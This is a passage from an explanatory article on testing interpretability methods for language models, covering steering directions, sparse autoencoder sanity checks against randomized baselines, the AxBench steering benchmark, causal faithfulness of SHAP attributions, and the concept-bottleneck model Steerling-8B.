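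Here $Jv$ lists how fast each token's logit changes, and $r$ is 1 for the concept's words and 0 for all others. The standard deviations $\sigma_p$ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. The factors measure how strongly the direction affects the output, how much probability the concept's words can gain in that context, and whether the change favors those words.

Suppose the concept has a single word, and moving along $v$ raises only that word's logit, at a rate of 1. The word's probability then rises at a rate of $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$ if it starts at 0.3, but only about 0.001 if it starts at 0.001.

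Differences of means affected the output 90% more than random directions did, and probes affected it 38% more. In some contexts, moving along a concept's direction suppressed the concept. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to directions that strongly affect the output, median steering performance improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and detection fell by only 3%. The best direction for detecting a concept therefore differs from the best one for changing it, much as a CAV can tilt away from its concept to cancel noise.

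### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only a concept that someone has named. A sparse autoencoder tries to find many concepts at once, without labels. Its encoder turns a list of activations $x$ into a much longer list $z$ that is mostly zeros, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from it:

$$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j + b$$

Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few nonzero entries. Each direction $d_j$ is a feature, and $z_j$ is its strength for a particular token. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept, and they usually name it by having another language model describe the texts that activate it most. Jørgensen and Hansen treat the autoencoder as a set of linear probes with unknown labels.

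### Randomizing the language model

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, cite Adebayo and colleagues as the source of their test. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained separate sparse autoencoders on several versions of each:

- the trained model
- the model before any training
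- the model with its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance, either with or without its embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input)
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random numbers for every token, so that no word had a consistent representation

The researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used that description to judge whether marked tokens in new examples activated the feature. In many settings, the scores for the randomized models were close to those for the trained model, while the control was near chance. The gap was wider for the smallest models.

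The examples suggest why. In an untrained model, one feature responded to "trainers" and another to "papers". Such features are easy to describe, but they reflect only which word the model received. Similarly, the outline of a bird in a saliency map comes from the photograph rather than from training.

Heap and colleagues therefore also measured the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens, which is zero for a feature that responds to only one token and higher when the activation is spread more widely. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but tended to stay low in the randomized ones. Some features of the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to many tokens and still had accurate descriptions, which is better evidence of learned concepts than a high average score.

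The average description score fails as evidence of learning because even a random network preserves information about which word it received, so a feature for "papers" may describe that network correctly. Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that autoencoders find learned features in trained models. They cite two earlier studies in which trained and random models differed clearly, one on single-layer language models and one on models that play chess.

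### Randomizing the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the autoencoder. They froze either the decoder's directions or the encoder's weights at random values and trained the rest. In a third version, they trained the decoder's directions but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher.

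The table shows results for one type of autoencoder on a middle layer of Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters. Reconstruction is the share of the activations' variance that the autoencoder reproduces. Probing is the accuracy of detecting a concept from a single feature, where guessing gives 0.5. Editing tests whether changing features can make the model output that Paris is in Japan while still outputting that Parisians speak French. The editing score averages success at making the change and success at preserving everything else.

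| Autoencoder | Reconstruction | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Nearly frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Feature descriptions were also almost as accurate for the nearly frozen decoder (0.88) as for the fully trained one (0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their random baselines match trained autoencoders.

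That is too strong, because the baseline that comes closest differs from measure to measure. An edit that changed nothing would score 0.5, since it would preserve everything else perfectly but fail completely to make the intended change. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is therefore close to the score for no editing. Across all the models and layers in the significance tests, the fully trained autoencoder was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

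The nearly frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. If $r$ is a random starting direction and $f$ is a useful direction at right angles to it, the decoder can learn

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

This stays within the limit but has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $f$. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The good editing score may therefore come from what the decoder learned.

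The probing result is harder to dismiss. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will track a concept by chance. They also tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features that varied widely in frequency. Three of the four types reproduced 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most frequent ones.

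Later work suggests that the answer depends on the test. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which a frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained ones at controlling how a model decides which person a sentence refers to. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the tests. At some settings, two of them gave lower scores the longer an autoencoder trained. Only seven of 34 measures showed a clear difference among four similar designs. The most reliable general test was a version of probing with 113 datasets instead of five.

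Even a good score may not make an individual feature trustworthy. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) trained autoencoders on the same model from different random starting points and matched fewer than 4% of their features at a cosine similarity of 0.7. Someone who names a feature and builds an explanation on it might not find that feature again after retraining the autoencoder.

### Simple directions against autoencoder features

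*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, compares autoencoder features with simpler ways to steer a model toward a concept. A language model gives each steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single zero makes the score zero. This prevents a method from scoring well by just repeating the concept's name.

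On the benchmark, even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked much better than editing activations. Jørgensen and Hansen consider that comparison somewhat unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions.

They also blame the labels AxBench used for the autoencoder features. They instead matched features to the tags users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. With these changes, the autoencoders came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute, but still did worse than prompting.

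This reply shows that some autoencoder features steer well. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best-matching pairs of features and labels, after discarding features that seemed unlikely to affect the output. A user who starts with a particular concept may find no good feature for it. Jørgensen and Hansen's procedure also needs labeled examples, which would be enough to compute a difference of means directly.

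### Attributions and interventions

Attribution methods can score autoencoder features instead of pixels. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether such scores predict what happens when someone changes a feature. Using 32,768 features from a middle layer of GPT-2 Small, they trained a linear probe and a small neural network probe to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They then used SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input to score the features' importance to each probe.

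For the intervention, the researchers raised one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how this changed the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful". The table shows the rank correlations between scores and effects for 116 features. An asterisk marks correlations that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Probe | Score | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
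| Linear | All three methods (identical here) | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Linear | Probe weight | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Neural | SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Neural | Integrated gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Neural | Gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

For the neural probe, the three methods agreed with each other (0.42 to 0.80) much better than they agreed with the interventions. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is faithful.

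Sampling error explains the near-zero value for direction in the first row more simply than unfaithful attributions do. For a linear probe, a feature's average attribution is its weight times the difference between its average activation in the test sentences and in a set of background sentences. Both sets come from the same collection, so the difference is mostly sampling error. With a weight of 2, a test average of 0.28 and a background average of 0.30, the attribution is −0.04. A different background sample with an average of 0.26 would make it +0.04.

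Attributions for single sentences avoid this problem, but among active features their correlation with the direction of the effect was still only 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural probe. Because the attributions explain the probe but the interventions change GPT-2, even a perfect explanation of the probe could fail this test if GPT-2 uses the features differently than the probe does.

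Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences in ways that let them know which features had changed. When they added a positive or negative clause, SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time. When they deleted the word that carried the sentiment, it did so 52% of the time, close to chance. They suspect that a deletion changes many features slightly. The baseline may also contribute, because a feature that is usually inactive gets almost no attribution once the deletion turns it off.

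### Controls without pictures

Random controls and interventions also work for language models because neither needs an image. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) re-examines a claim about where language models plan lines of poetry. It registered predictions for controls with random features and random weights before running them. As predicted, the effect was absent in models with random or shuffled weights.

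Comparing maps by eye does not work for language models, because a list of features cannot be visually compared with an edge detector's output. A fluent description can also be as misleading as a familiar outline. Heap and colleagues' measure of how many tokens activate a feature is a better check for text.

Pixel baselines have no direct equivalent in text either. There is no black or blurred version of a sentence, and ROAD's method of filling a gap from neighboring pixels makes no sense for words. Xie and Al-Moubayed used average activations as their baseline. They rejected a baseline of zero because about 87% of the features are zero at any time and would get no credit.

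### Training the model to support its explanations

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a Guide Labs study with Julius Adebayo as last author, argues that better tests will not solve the problem. Ordinary training rewards only prediction, so nothing makes a gradient, a probe or an autoencoder feature correspond to what the model uses. The paper calls for developers to train for faithfulness, which requires that an explanation predict the effect of an intervention and that the model have encountered that kind of intervention during training.

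Their language model, Steerling-8B, learns by filling in masked tokens, so a masked word is a familiar input. The importance of word $i$ to the logit $\ell_y$ of an output token $y$ is the drop when the mask replaces the word:

$$\alpha_i = \ell_y(x) - \ell_y(x \text{ with word } i \text{ masked})$$

This answers the objection to gray holes in photographs. It does not solve the problem of redundant features.

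The model also has a concept bottleneck just before its output, trained with labels for more than 33,000 concepts. Every logit is a sum of the concepts' contributions $\phi_c$ and a remainder $\rho$:

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

If "sports" contributes 3 to a logit of 5, removing that contribution lowers the logit to exactly 2, a result that no attribution method for an ordinary network guarantees.

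Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. They also found that the loss in performance from the bottleneck did not grow with scale. These results weaken the usual objection that an interpretable model must perform poorly.

The exact sum covers only the last step, from concepts to logits, not how the model derived the concepts from the text. A concept's name can also be wrong. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" variable that also carries hidden information about gender, which would make the explanation misleading even though the arithmetic is right. Checking the names still requires the kind of tests that CAVs need.

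Their approach is also of limited use to someone who already has an ordinary model. Madsen and colleagues say that developers can apply it during fine-tuning, with weaker guarantees, but the resulting explanations would describe the fine-tuned model rather than the original.
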